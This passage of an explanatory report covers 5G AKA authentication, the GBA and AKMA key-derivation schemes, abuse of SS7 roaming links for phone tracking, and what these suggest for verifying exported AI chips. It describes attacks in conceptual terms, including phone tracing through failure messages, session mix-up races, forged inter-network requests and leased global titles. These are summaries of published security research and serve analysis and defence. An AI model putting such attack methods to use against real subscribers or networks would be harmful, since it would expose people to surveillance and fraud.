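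| Visited network | It shares the session key with the right phone | K and the channel between the networks | No |
| Phone | The home network approved this session with this visited network | K | Yes |
| Phone | It shares the session key with this visited network | K and the channel between the networks | Yes |

With home confirmation, the home network's assurance depends only on K, so it holds if the visited network is dishonest and even if an attacker controls the channel. The visited network's assurance is weaker because it also depends on the channel.

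The results for the phone depend on key confirmation, in which the two sides show that they have the same session key, K_SEAF. The token AUTN does not contain the visited network's name, so a phone can accept a genuine challenge from an impostor. The impostor does not know K_SEAF, so it fails once the phone requires a message protected with that key. But the June 2018 text did not clearly require the phone to wait for such a message, and Basin and colleagues thought it risky to leave this check to whichever procedure came next.

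They proposed two repairs and proved that either one would work. One adds the name to the tag that the card checks:

MAC = f1(K, SQN ‖ RAND ‖ SNname)

In the other proposal, the visited network finishes by sending the phone one message with a tag made from the session key. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild independently proposed adding the name to the tag.

### Sessions that get mixed up

In the June 2018 protocol, the visited network received K_SEAF and the subscriber number in different messages. Basin and colleagues found that if two phones authenticated at the same time, the network could attach one phone's key to the other customer's number, and the wrong customer might then be billed. 3GPP had introduced this weakness in March 2018, when it moved the subscriber number to the last message.

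The October 2018 change appears to close this gap, because the key and the number now arrive together. If the Polish network received another customer's pair, the key would not match the phone it was serving, so the connection would fail.

Cremers and Dehnel-Wild found a similar problem inside the home network. They also used Tamarin, to study a draft from December 2017, but modelled the credential store and the authentication server separately. The attacker records the encrypted subscriber number that a victim's phone sends. He also buys a SIM card from the same operator and extracts its key. He then starts two authentications at almost the same time, one by replaying the victim's encrypted number and the other with his own card.

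The draft did not require the credential store to label its replies. If the authentication server used the attacker's vector for the victim's session, the networks would open a session in the victim's name with a key that the attacker could compute. He could run up charges on her account, though he could not read her real traffic. The attack depends on a race condition, and the researchers had no 5G equipment to test it on. They acknowledged that other safeguards in a real network might prevent it.

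They proposed that each request carry a new random number, which the reply would repeat. The number has to come from inside the network, because an attacker who could choose it would use the same one for both sessions. Some members of 3GPP's security group replied that equipment makers could deal with the problem themselves. The group later agreed that the race could occur and asked the engineers who write the detailed protocols how they would prevent it.

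3GPP still does not list such a random number among the data that the authentication server sends to the credential store. Two other features now reduce the risk. When a request contains an encrypted subscriber number, the credential store returns the decrypted number with the vector, so the server can check which subscriber the vector belongs to. The networks also exchange these messages over HTTP, the protocol used on the web, which pairs each reply with its request. 3GPP's *5 Services offered by the AUSF* specifies, for example, that the home network sends its authentication result in an HTTP reply.

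### Tracking a phone by its error messages

Encrypting the subscriber number prevents a fake base station from getting it just by asking the phone. Basin and colleagues proved that 5G AKA prevents tracing by an attacker who only listens, but they found that an attacker who also transmits can still trace a phone.

The attacker records one genuine challenge sent to the traveller's phone. Days later, he sends the same challenge to a phone near his base station. If the phone belongs to someone else, the tag is wrong for that card and the phone reports a MAC failure. If the phone is the traveller's, the tag is right but the sequence number is old, so the phone reports a synchronisation failure. The attacker then knows that she is nearby, without learning her number or any key.

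Arapinis and colleagues had described a version of this attack on 3G in 2012. Under the January 2026 specification, the phone still gives the reason for the failure, so an attacker can still tell the two cases apart. Basin and colleagues warned that a fix would require significant changes, because the phone would have to hide the reason from the attacker while still letting the home network correct its counter.

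They also questioned whether 5G needs sequence numbers at all. Older SIM cards could not generate good random numbers, but a card must do so to encrypt a subscriber number. Such a card could therefore send its own random challenge to the home network. In 3G, the need to make vectors in advance prevented this, but a 5G home network makes each vector on request.

### What has changed since 2018

Besides delaying the release of K_SEAF, 3GPP has made the last step of 5G AKA stricter. The visited network must now send the protected message in step 9, and the phone must wait for it. This has much the same effect as Basin and colleagues' second repair. 3GPP gives a different explanation, which is that the phone does not store its new K_AUSF until the message arrives. 3GPP has not adopted the other repair, so AUTN still does not name the visited network.

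The home network can now also trigger a new authentication, using a procedure in 3GPP's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G system* (2024) that was not in the 2018 text. A key authority with the same power could ask for a new check on a chip without waiting for the inspector.

ETSI specified new algorithms in January 2026. Its *Specification of the MILENAGE-256 algorithm set* (2026) covers a 256-bit version of the functions that the card and the home network share. Its *Specification of an example algorithm for f5** function for MILENAGE and Tuak* (2026) adds another function alongside f5 and f5*, which hide the sequence number.

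5G AKA still depends on one shared secret, K. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild thought relying only on shared keys was "wholly inadequate in 2018" and wanted future standards to add a public-key exchange, which could protect past traffic even if someone stole K. 3GPP's Release 20 signalling specification, *24.501v20.0.0*, still uses 5G AKA.

### The channel between the two networks

The visited network has no secret it can use to check what the home network sends. It accepts a challenge and the accompanying hash because they arrive over a channel it treats as a connection to the home network.

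Suppose an attacker can insert messages into that channel. He makes up a challenge and an answer, sends the Polish network the challenge and the hash of the answer, and has a device in Warsaw return the answer. The hash matches. He then sends a report of success with a session key he has chosen. The Polish network has now accepted a customer the Portuguese operator has no record of, and the attacker needed neither a SIM card nor anyone's long-term key.

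After adding their random numbers to the protocol, Cremers and Dehnel-Wild also found that an attacker who could only read messages between the networks could learn session keys, and the visited network could no longer verify which phone it was serving. An attacker who could also change messages could make the two networks disagree about which customer their messages concerned. K stayed secret in every case.

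If an operator let the police read the channel for lawful interception of calls, the police could also impersonate a network to the phone.

But the damage from a dishonest visited network can be contained. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild let the attacker take over every visited network except the one the phone was using. With the visited network's name added to the tag, they found no violation of the guarantees, although they could not determine with Tamarin whether an attacker could replay a session key. With that change, a corrupt operator in a third country would not endanger the traveller's session in Warsaw.

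The standard protects the channel with gateways at the border of each network. Under the June 2018 rules, the gateways must authenticate each other, protect every message against tampering and encrypt authentication vectors, keys and location data. The receiving gateway must also be able to check that the sender is entitled to the network identity it uses. A large quantum computer could threaten the certificates the gateways rely on and the encryption of the subscriber number.

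An inspector of AI chips would be in the same position as the Polish operator. Anyone who could forge messages from the key authority could make a counterfeit chip pass inspection, no matter how well the real chips protected their keys.

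## Keys derived from the SIM card for services outside the phone network

A visited network is a phone operator with roaming contracts and equipment built for AKA. An inspector of AI chips would have neither, and would be more like an electricity company checking that a reading came from its own meter. The mobile standards cover this case too. If the meter contains a SIM card, the card's home operator can give the company a key derived from the card's long-term secret key, K, without revealing K.

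3GPP first set out the method, which engineers call GBA, in *Generic Authentication Architecture (GAA); Generic Bootstrapping Architecture* (2004). "Bootstrapping" here means using one shared secret to set up another.

### GBA step by step

The home operator runs a bootstrapping server, which sits between its own key database and outside services. 3GPP assumes that the device and the service start with no shared secret. For the meter, the procedure runs as follows:

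1. The meter contacts the electricity company's server, which replies that it requires a GBA key.
2. The meter contacts the bootstrapping server, which fetches one authentication vector from the operator's database.
3. The meter and the bootstrapping server run AKA, much as a phone and a 3G network would. The bootstrapping server checks the answer.
4. Both sides join the two resulting session keys to make a 256-bit bootstrapping key, Ks = CK ‖ IK. The bootstrapping server sends the meter an identifier for this key and an expiry time.
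5. The meter derives a key for the electricity company, called Ks_NAF, and sends the company the identifier.
6. The company forwards the identifier to the bootstrapping server, along with its own name.
7. The bootstrapping server checks that the company is entitled to use that name. It then derives the same Ks_NAF and sends it to the company with the expiry time.

NAF stands for "network application function", 3GPP's term for the service. The formula for the service's key is

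Ks_NAF = KDF(Ks, "gba-me", RAND, IMPI, NAF_Id)

where "gba-me" is a fixed label, RAND is the challenge from the AKA run and IMPI is the subscriber's identity. NAF_Id is the service's internet domain name followed by a code for the security protocol it uses. This is verifier binding again, but the name now belongs to a company that need not have anything to do with phones.

The identifier looks like an email address, with the challenge written as text before the @ sign and the name of the bootstrapping server after it. The company uses the server name to work out which operator to ask. An eavesdropper who reads the identifier learns the challenge, which is useless without K.

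One bootstrapping key, Ks, can produce keys for many services, and the operator decides how long Ks lasts. A service can stop using its own key early but cannot keep using it after Ks expires.

A service in another operator's network requests its key through a proxy in that network, which confirms the service's name to the home operator. The home operator therefore relies on the other operator to identify the service.

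In the basic version of GBA, the SIM card gives CK and IK to the device, which derives the other keys. Malicious software on the device might steal Ks and derive every service's key. A stronger version keeps CK, IK and Ks on the card, and can also keep a service's key there. 3GPP did not make this version compulsory because, as it noted in 2004, operators would have had to issue new cards to every customer who wanted to take part.

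### Messages that nobody knew in advance

An authentication vector contains one precomputed answer, which is enough to identify a card. It is not enough to authenticate a customer's meter reading for the electricity company, because the phone operator cannot compute a tag for a reading that does not exist yet.

With Ks_NAF, the company can check a tag on any message. Suppose it sends the meter a random challenge, and the meter replies with a reading of 4,812 kilowatt-hours and a tag:

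tag = MAC(Ks_NAF, challenge ‖ reading)

The company computes the tag itself and compares it with the one it received. The tags differ if somebody has changed the reading to 3,812 or replayed last month's reply to an older challenge. An inspector could check a chip's report of its firmware in the same way, even if the key authority did not know the report's contents in advance.

This formula is an illustration, since each service that uses GBA defines its own message format. A service can use the key to set up an encrypted connection with TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. 3GPP warns that GBA alone does not guarantee that a key is new. If the service's own protocol does not protect against replay, the service must require a new AKA run or keep a record of used keys.

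The company can also choose its own challenges and check as many messages as it likes without contacting the operator again. The shared secret data in the North American system let visited networks do the same. In both systems, a thief who steals the key can use it repeatedly. GBA limits the damage by giving the key an expiry time and tying it to one service's name.

### What a dishonest service could do

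The company and the meter hold the same key, so the company can forge any message from the meter. It could invent a reading of 9,000 kilowatt-hours and attach a valid tag. If the customer disputed the bill, a court could not tell from the tag whether the reading came from the meter or the company. A digital signature would be better evidence, because the company could not forge it. An inspector who used a shared key to accuse a chip's owner of cheating would have the same difficulty convincing a third country.

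The company could also give its key to someone else, who could then impersonate either the company or the meter to the other until the key expired.

But the company could not pose as the meter to a water supplier that also used GBA. The water supplier's key comes from the same Ks but a different name, and the company cannot compute Ks from its own key because the derivation is one-way. For the same reason, a thief who obtained Ks could not compute K.

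3GPP requires this separation so that an attacker who breaks into one service cannot use the breach to attack the others. The home operator has to trust the bootstrapping server with authentication vectors, but services only with derived keys.

The separation depends on the operator checking that each company requests keys only in its own name. If the electricity company could make a request in the water supplier's name, it would receive the water supplier's key. Two applications that share a domain name and a protocol code also share a key, and 3GPP warns that this could compromise both.

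| Stolen key | Who holds it | What a thief could do | How long the theft matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ks_NAF | The device and one service | Forge messages between the device and that service | Until the key expires |
| Ks | The device or its SIM card, and the bootstrapping server | Derive the key for any service | Until Ks expires |
| K | The SIM card and the home operator's key database | Answer any challenge and derive all the other keys | Until the operator replaces the card |

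### AKMA, the 5G version

ETSI's *Authentication and Key Management for Applications (AKMA)* (2020) introduced a newer method. It derives keys for services from K_AUSF, a key the device and its home network already share after 5G authentication, so it doesn't need a separate AKA run. The telecoms blog 3G4G (2023) describes AKMA as the successor to GBA and to BEST, a similar system for low-power devices.

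The October 2025 edition, also from ETSI, derives the service's key in two steps:

K_AKMA = KDF(K_AUSF, "AKMA", SUPI)

K_AF = KDF(K_AKMA, AF_ID)

SUPI is the permanent subscriber number, and AF_ID is the service's domain name and protocol code, as in GBA. The home network gives K_AKMA to an anchor server, which does the job of GBA's bootstrapping server, and the meter computes its own copy. The network and the meter also derive the same identifier from K_AUSF, so the operator does not need to send one. This identifier also serves as a temporary name for the device, according to 3GPP Highlights, the standards body's magazine.

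The meter puts the identifier in its first message to the electricity company. The company forwards the identifier, along with the company's own name, to a gateway that the home operator runs for outside services. If the operator approves the request, the company receives K_AF and an expiry time. The company never receives the permanent subscriber number. The operator can send a separate external identifier with the key, or send the key with no identity attached.

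AKMA therefore removes steps 2 to 4 of the GBA procedure. The meter can contact the company without first finding a bootstrapping server or exchanging extra messages with its operator.

But a new key is harder to get with AKMA. With GBA, the company can ask for one at any time, and the meter runs AKA again over any internet connection. With AKMA, K_AKMA changes only when the device next authenticates to the 5G network. If K_AF expires before then and the company requests a replacement, the derivation produces the same key, so a thief with a copy could go on using it. The anchor server can ask the home network to authenticate the device again, but the home network decides whether to do so.

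The home operator also checks whether the device is roaming before issuing a key, and can refuse if its policy does not allow the service in the visited network. If the device later moves to another network, the operator can notify the service, which may then turn off its encryption or stop running. ETSI notes that turning off encryption could allow lawful interception in the visited network. If a key authority for AI chips had similar powers, it could block inspections in a particular country by withholding keys.

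### Slow uptake

3GPP uses GBA in some of its own standards, including one for mobile broadcasting, but there is little evidence of wider commercial use. In *Solutions to Enhance IoT Authentication Using SIM Cards (UICC)* (2016), GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, recommended several methods for connected devices, including GBA. It cautioned that such methods, though standardised, might not yet be in commercial use. That was 12 years after the first GBA drafts. 3GPP's Release 20 signalling specification still makes AKMA support optional for phones.

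GSMA's *Leveraging the SIM to Secure IoT Services* describes four projects that operators were working on in 2018. At least three used the SIM card without using GBA:

- Telefónica and Amazon Web Services put a certificate on the SIM card of a smart meter, which then used it to connect to Amazon's platform. This was a demonstration, and Telefónica was offering the service to interested customers project by project.
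- Taiwan Mobile and the software company Able Device demonstrated a way to replace the default passcodes that meters have when they leave the factory. They hoped to have a commercial product in 2019.
- China Unicom and the internet company Tencent were already authenticating smart watches and other devices for customers. Each SIM card had a unique key and a small program that used it to make temporary session keys.

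The people running these projects mostly gave commercial reasons why SIM-based security was hard to sell. Telefónica's Vicente Segura said that installing credentials device by device cost "maybe a euro per device", and that the SIM-based service might not make sense for simple temperature sensors. Telefónica had not decided how to charge for the service, and Taiwan Mobile's Hermann Huang also thought the business model was unsettled. Roger Dewey of Able Device said that operators do not generally give outsiders access to the SIM card, so a project had to be large enough to justify it.

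These comments are about SIM-based security in general, not GBA in particular, and come from people who were trying to sell it. GSMA's 2016 paper adds the technical obstacle that developers needed a simple programming interface before they would use credentials stored on the card. It also cites a forecast that 19 billion of the 27 billion connected devices in 2025 would use short-range wireless links such as Wi-Fi. These devices usually have no SIM card.

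A euro per device would hardly matter for a data-centre AI chip. The phone operators' reluctance to open their systems to outsiders is more relevant, because a key authority would have to answer requests from inspectors it did not control.

### From shared keys to certificates

The GSMA has promoted the SIM card as a "root of trust", meaning a secure component on which the rest of a device's security can depend. Its *Common Implementation Guide to Using the SIM as a ‘Root of Trust’* (2019) describes seven scenarios, of which three rely on certificates, three on shared keys and one on GBA. The guide is not binding on operators, and the companies in its examples are invented.

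In the three shared-key scenarios, different companies hold the keys:

- In the first, the card maker derives two keys from each card's root key. It gives one to the phone operator and the other to the electricity company. The company makes a new key for the meter and encrypts it, and the operator delivers it without being able to read it. The card maker could still compute both of the original keys.
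- In another, a key-management firm holds both the card's key and the company's. It decrypts each meter reading and encrypts it again for the company, so it can read all of them.
- In the third, the card maker derives the keys for a whole batch of cards from one master key and each card's serial number. The electricity company receives the master key and shares it with a security service. Either could then check any meter in the batch, but a single theft would expose every card.

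In the GBA scenario, a car's communications unit leaves the factory with a SIM card but no certificate, so the manufacturer's server cannot recognise it. The unit authenticates through GBA, and the phone operator gives the server a key for an encrypted connection. Over this connection, the unit sends a public key it has generated, and the server returns a signed certificate. The car can then use the certificate to connect to the manufacturer's other servers.

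The vehicle therefore uses GBA to prove its identity the first time, and uses the certificate after that. A server that trusts the manufacturer's signature can check the certificate without asking the phone operator for a key. Telefónica's project also used certificates, because Amazon's platform required devices to authenticate with them.

NVIDIA's data-centre chips already have a private key and a chain of certificates, so they would not need a shared key to obtain their first certificate.

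## Contracts and abuse between operators

The Portuguese operator sends vectors to Warsaw because it has a roaming agreement with the Polish operator. This contract sets prices and billing terms and commits each operator to serve the other's customers. Once the agreement is in force and engineers have tested the link, the home network answers any request for vectors that appears to come from its partner, without negotiating over individual travellers.

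The GSMA provides model contracts, billing formats and a directory in which operators list their network codes and the addresses of their equipment. *Bad Connection* (Miller and Lange, 2026), an investigation by the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, reports that more than a thousand operators are connected in this way. A thousand operators would need 499,500 contracts if every pair signed one. Many operators therefore use roaming hubs, which give access to many partners through one contract, and interconnect carriers, which carry the messages.

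### Who pays whom

The Polish operator logs the traveller's calls and data use and sends the records to the Portuguese operator, usually through a clearing house, a company that checks and converts billing records for many operators. If Portuguese customers run up €40,000 of charges in Poland in one month and Polish customers run up €30,000 in Portugal, the Portuguese operator pays the difference of €10,000.

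These payments give both sides a reason to authenticate phones properly. The Polish operator cannot collect money for serving someone who is not the Portuguese operator's customer. The Portuguese operator wants to answer authentication requests quickly, because its customers will complain if they cannot connect in Warsaw. Either company could lose the agreement if the other caught it cheating.

Some frauds are possible even when authentication works correctly. A criminal can get a genuine SIM card under a false name, take it abroad and call premium-rate numbers whose owners pay him a share. The home operator then owes the visited operator for calls that its customer will never pay for. The longer the home operator waits for the usage records, the more it loses. Since 2008, GSMA rules have required visited networks to send these records within about four hours, and a network that sends them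 late may have to bear the loss.

A dishonest visited operator can also inflate its bills. In 5G, the home operator can confirm that a traveller's SIM card answered in a session with the visited network, but not how much data the traveller then used.

Surveillance doesn't produce a bill, so the home operator's accountants wouldn't notice when someone asks a network for a phone's location or keys. The customer is harmed and usually never finds out.

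### SS7 and the demonstrations of 2014

2G and 3G networks send each other requests over Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), a set of protocols that dates from 1975. Its designers expected only trustworthy phone companies to use it, so SS7 has no way to check who sent a message. 4G networks use a newer protocol, Diameter, which supports authentication and encryption between operators. Miller and Lange report that operators have largely failed to turn these protections on.

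In December 2014 two German researchers, Tobias Engel and Karsten Nohl, publicly demonstrated attacks that an outsider with access to SS7 could carry out. Engel showed how to follow a phone's location and redirect its calls. Nohl's team intercepted a text message to a German politician who had agreed to the test. The team could decrypt the message without breaking the encryption because a network would release the temporary key in response to an SS7 request.

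The long-term key, K, stayed secret throughout. The attack worked because the networks gave a session key to someone who should not have had it.

These tests involved people who had consented, and did not show how often anyone used the same methods secretly. Journalists, researchers and regulators have since provided some evidence on that question.

### Surveillance through leased addresses

An SS7 message carries the sender's network address, called a global title, which looks like an ordinary mobile number. Some operators lease these addresses to other companies, including small mobile brands, text-messaging services and firms that check whether a phone number is valid. Ofcom's *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security* (2025), a decision by the UK communications regulator, explains that when one of these companies sends a message, the receiving network sees the operator's address, so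 the message seems to come from an established operator.

Ofcom found 85 leasing arrangements between eight lessors and 75 lessees. The count includes operators in the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man, which also use UK-style numbers. Ofcom commissioned a study from Enea, which sells signalling firewalls and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Enea linked thousands of these addresses to malicious messages between January 2020 and February 2024.

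Ofcom compared Enea's 64 main examples, some of them groups of addresses, with what operators had told it. About 40% came from three of the known lessors. About 30% belonged to four operators that had said they did not lease addresses, and about a quarter used number ranges that nobody was entitled to use.

Press investigations cited by Ofcom describe some of the targets. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a surveillance company used leased addresses to try to find Princess Latifa al-Maktoum as she fled her father, the ruler of Dubai. Lighthouse Reports linked leased addresses to the extraction of location data from a Mexican journalist's phone the day before the journalist was murdered. Citizen Lab (2023) traced the tracking of phones in African countries to an operator owned by Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security.

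Miller and Lange found two more campaigns, which used the identities of operators in many countries to try to locate phones. They counted over 500 attempts in one campaign and over 15,700 in the other, both since late 2022. These totals include attempts that firewalls blocked. In November 2024, one of the groups spent about four hours trying to locate one company executive, using eleven operator identities from nine countries.

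The researchers do not accuse the operators whose names appeared in the messages, because a tracker can lease an address, buy access from an intermediary or forge the sender's name. They think a commercial surveillance company working for governments was probably involved.

The tracking continued after it was publicized. In 2023, Citizen Lab identified one Swedish address as a frequent source of it, and Miller and Lange counted more than 1,700 further attacks from that address between October 2023 and April 2025.

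### Requests for vectors

Most of these messages were requests for a phone's location, but a few were for authentication data. Miller and Lange list two such requests from September 2023 as attempts to intercept communications. In February 2025 the sender behind the larger campaign made ten requests for one person's authentication data, under the names of operators in five countries. The requests were malformed, and a firewall blocked them. The researchers think the sender was testing the target network's defences before asking for the phone's location.

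Three weaknesses make such requests worth trying. One is that anyone who can send messages over the link can make them, because an SS7 home network cannot verify that a request comes from its partner, and a Diameter home network usually does not.

The home network also cannot distinguish a legitimate request for vectors from a malicious one. When the traveller lands in Warsaw, the Polish network requests vectors, and a spy working inside that network would send exactly the same request. Stronger authentication of the sender would not help, because the spy's request would also come from the Polish network.

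Finally, the home network cannot recall a vector it has already sent, even if it learns an hour later that the request was false.

### Firewalls and codes of conduct

Operators responded to the early reports of SS7 tracking by installing signalling firewalls, and the GSMA issued guidelines for configuring them. A firewall inspects messages arriving from other networks. It can reject types of message that a foreign network has no reason to send, and messages whose sender does not match the directory. It can also compare a request with the customer's last known position. If the customer made a call in Lisbon ten minutes ago, a request from Warsaw is probably false.

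But a firewall cannot block every request for vectors without ending roaming, and a spy who claims to be in the same country as the traveller will pass the location test. More generally, Ofcom says that some attacks use the same types of message as legitimate services. Attackers also spread their messages over several networks to hide the pattern.

Deployment has been slow, according to industry surveys that Miller and Lange cite. They also found that one interconnect carrier had delivered a message combining a Thai operator's equipment name with a Chinese operator's network name, a mismatch carriers are supposed to reject.

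GSMA advises its members not to lease addresses, and in 2023 it published a code of conduct for those that still do. Under the code, lessors should check lessees' backgrounds, route lessees' traffic through their own networks and control which messages lessees can send. As a trade association, GSMA cannot force members to comply. Two years later, no lessor had signed the code, and none of those Ofcom questioned had fully implemented it. The lessor with the most thorough controls still appeared in Enea's findings.

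Ofcom concluded that the market would not correct the problem, because lessors are unlikely to be harmed themselves. It banned new leases in April 2025. Existing leases had to end by April 2026, except in two special cases, which had until October. The ban covers only UK operators and SS7 addresses, so a tracker can still lease an address elsewhere or use Diameter.

The scale of the problem in the United States is disputed. In March 2024, the FCC asked carriers what they had done to prevent location tracking (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Requests Comment on Implementation of Measures*, 2024). According to 404 Media, the carriers' trade association replied that four large companies had detected no such tracking of people in the country since 2018. Kevin Briggs, an official at the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, told the FCC that there had been recent attacks. Both statements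 could be true if the carriers' systems missed the attacks.

CISA commissioned an expert report on SS7 in 2022 but did not publish it. In November 2025, US senators Wyden and Warner called for its release and for mandatory minimum security standards for phone companies. The privacy group EPIC obtained a redacted copy through a lawsuit and announced this in November 2026. According to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026), the warning of a "perilous" situation had reached the government four years earlier. Salt Typhoon is a Chinese state hacking group that broke into US phone companies.

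### The 5G border proxy

The 5G standard puts gateways called security edge protection proxies at the border of each network. They check who is sending each request, so an outsider could not pose as a Polish operator just by putting its name on a message. The standard lets interconnect carriers change only permitted fields of a message in transit, and they must sign each change.

5G AKA also makes a false request for an authentication vector less useful, because someone who cannot reach the right phone gets neither the answer nor the session key. It does not protect against false requests for a phone's location, which are a different kind of message.

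Miller and Lange report that Diameter still carries most 5G roaming, so these improvements do not yet protect most travellers. Many operators have added 5G radio equipment to a 4G core network, and a phone that roams this way still uses 4G authentication. Diameter also came with protections that operators did not turn on, which is a reason for caution about the new proxies.

A border proxy also cannot detect misuse by someone with legitimate access, or by an intruder inside a genuine operator. A message from hijacked equipment can carry the operator's real name and leave through its real proxy. In November 2026 Enea described a group it named SilentAir, which had hijacked equipment inside mobile networks to intercept calls and texts. Kovacs (2026) reported in *SilentAir Hackers Intercept Calls, SMS From Inside Mobile Networks* that the main targets were Taiwanese subscribers. Daws (2026)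 reported in *Enea identifies SilentAir spying on Asian mobile operators* that the stolen texts included login codes.

### If many governments could ask

If forty governments had the right to ask a key authority for challenges and answers for AI chips, the authority would face the same three problems as a home network.

A verification scheme for AI chips could check who sends each request from the start, which phone operators could not do because they already had decades of old equipment in service. Each inspector would sign its requests, and the authority would reject any without a valid signature. The rules would also have to stop inspectors from lending or renting out their access. Ofcom's findings suggest that asking inspectors whether they do this would not be enough, since four operators that denied leasing still appeared in the data.

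The purpose of a check is harder to verify. A government could request checks on a rival's chips to learn how many there are and, by timing the replies, roughly where they are, and its messages would look the same as those of an honest inspection. Phone networks offer no good solution to this, and the Vietnamese case shows that a state can be behind misuse. A treaty could limit the number of checks or require the host country to approve each one, but a host hiding a violation could then withhold approval.

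To reduce the harm from data already issued, the authority could copy 5G by sending one challenge at a time with a short expiry, tying the answer to the inspector's name, and giving the inspector only a hash of that answer. A stolen challenge would then be of little use without the chip. These measures would not protect the authority's store of long-term keys. Attackers have stolen from such stores before, including that of the South Korean operator SK Telecom, in a breach disclosed in 2025.

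The authority could also show each chip's owner a record of who asked about the chip and when. Phone customers have never had such a record, so the people with the most reason to object to the tracking did not know it was happening. For secret inspections, the authority could withhold the record until the inspection was over.

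## 2024 to 2026: how AI chips are verified now

NVIDIA's data-centre chips can already prove their identity with digital signatures, so a SIM-style scheme would have to replace or back up that system. Since 2024, researchers have proposed finding out where exported chips are by combining these signatures with measurements of how long the chips take to reply. In November 2026, NVIDIA began requiring some of its foreign customers to run software that reports their chips' locations.

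### What the chip signs and who checks it

NVIDIA acts as its own certificate authority, so the chain of certificates behind each chip's built-in private key ends with NVIDIA itself. A check then runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip takes fingerprints of the firmware it has loaded. At start-up it refuses firmware that lacks a valid signature.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the random number and the fingerprints.
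4. The verifier follows the certificates from the chip's public key up to NVIDIA's, then checks the signature on the report.
5. The verifier compares the fingerprints with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for genuine firmware.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the verifier is a protected area of the main processor, in the same server as the AI chip. A company that rents the server can use it to check that the chip is genuine before sending it confidential data. NVIDIA built the system for customers who do not trust their cloud provider, whereas a government checking for smuggled chips has to guard against the chip's owner.

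The verifier needs no secret for any of these steps. Regulators in Kuala Lumpur and Washington could check a report with the same public certificates if the chip's owner sent them the report. Neither would have to ask a key authority for a challenge, but both would rely on NVIDIA to certify the right keys and publish reference values honestly.

The chip's private key is the weak point. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that NVIDIA did not design the system to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, such as a smuggler. They list focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes among the tools that might extract a key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that leading AI chips have no region dedicated solely to security, and that individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken large companies'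 hardware protections.

### Timing the reply

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the main proposal for ping-based location verification, in 2024. The paper compares three ways to locate a chip.

| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The chip works out its own position, for example by GPS | 3 to 100 metres | Equipment costing about $200 can fake GPS signals, which may also not reach the inside of a data centre |
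| The chip reports nearby transmitters, such as cell towers or Wi-Fi routers | 50 to 500 metres | The transmitters are insecure, and most chips would need an added antenna |
| Landmarks time the chip's signed replies | 10 to 1,000 kilometres | The system needs a well-spread network of secure servers |

IAPS preferred the least precise method because it is the hardest to fake. Export controls also don't require an exact location, since it is often enough to show that a chip is not in a forbidden country. IAPS treats this as an easier problem than finding a chip that could be anywhere.

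Suppose an owner says a chip is in Singapore, roughly 2,000 kilometres from the Chinese coast. If a landmark in Singapore receives the chip's reply after 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,200 kilometres away and cannot be in China. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the limit is 6,000 kilometres, a range that includes most of China. The chip could then be in Shanghai or in Singapore behind a slow network, so somebody has to investigate.

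These limits assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, so an owner can't cheat them with a faster connection. Real internet traffic is slower, because light covers only about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre, cables bend and equipment adds delays. A verifier can get a tighter estimate by assuming typical internet speeds, but IAPS warns that an owner could then cheat by leasing dark fibre, which is otherwise unused cable. The chip's replies would arrive sooner than expected, making the chip seem closer than it is.

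IAPS thought chip designers could add the feature in software alone, and that setting it up and running it for several years would probably cost less than $1 million. AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

IAPS also draws a parallel with mobile networks, but with the handset rather than the SIM card. Networks can check a handset's serial number, the IMEI, against a blocklist of stolen phones. A thief can evade the blocklist by changing the number. Ping-based location verification is different because it needs a secret inside the chip, as SIM authentication does.

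### Pings compared with inspections

In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published a more detailed assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*. It covers physical inspections, video inspections, posting chips to an inspector, inventory software and three kinds of geolocation. It judges each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

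In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, co-author Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026) that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. All the other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The result is strong within the range of costs and smuggling patterns they assumed, but nobody has yet tested those assumptions by using a real ping system on smugglers. In a summary of its cost study, CSET recommends pings supplemented by a small number of inspections.

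CSET is less optimistic than IAPS was in 2024. It calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial", and says the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. It expects pings to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but nobody knows how much smuggling that would deter. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

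Timing also works only once a chip is running. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a later IAPS report, notes that pings give little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It suggests using pings as a first screen and sending inspectors when a result looks wrong. A video call is cheaper than a visit, but a dishonest owner could stage it or use AI to fake the footage.

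### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, possibly including regular check-ins with a server to verify location. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

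The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provision, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the law takes effect to require a mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip, as far as is practicable with techniques feasible when the law takes effect. The department can choose either pings or periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be a surprise, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrive.

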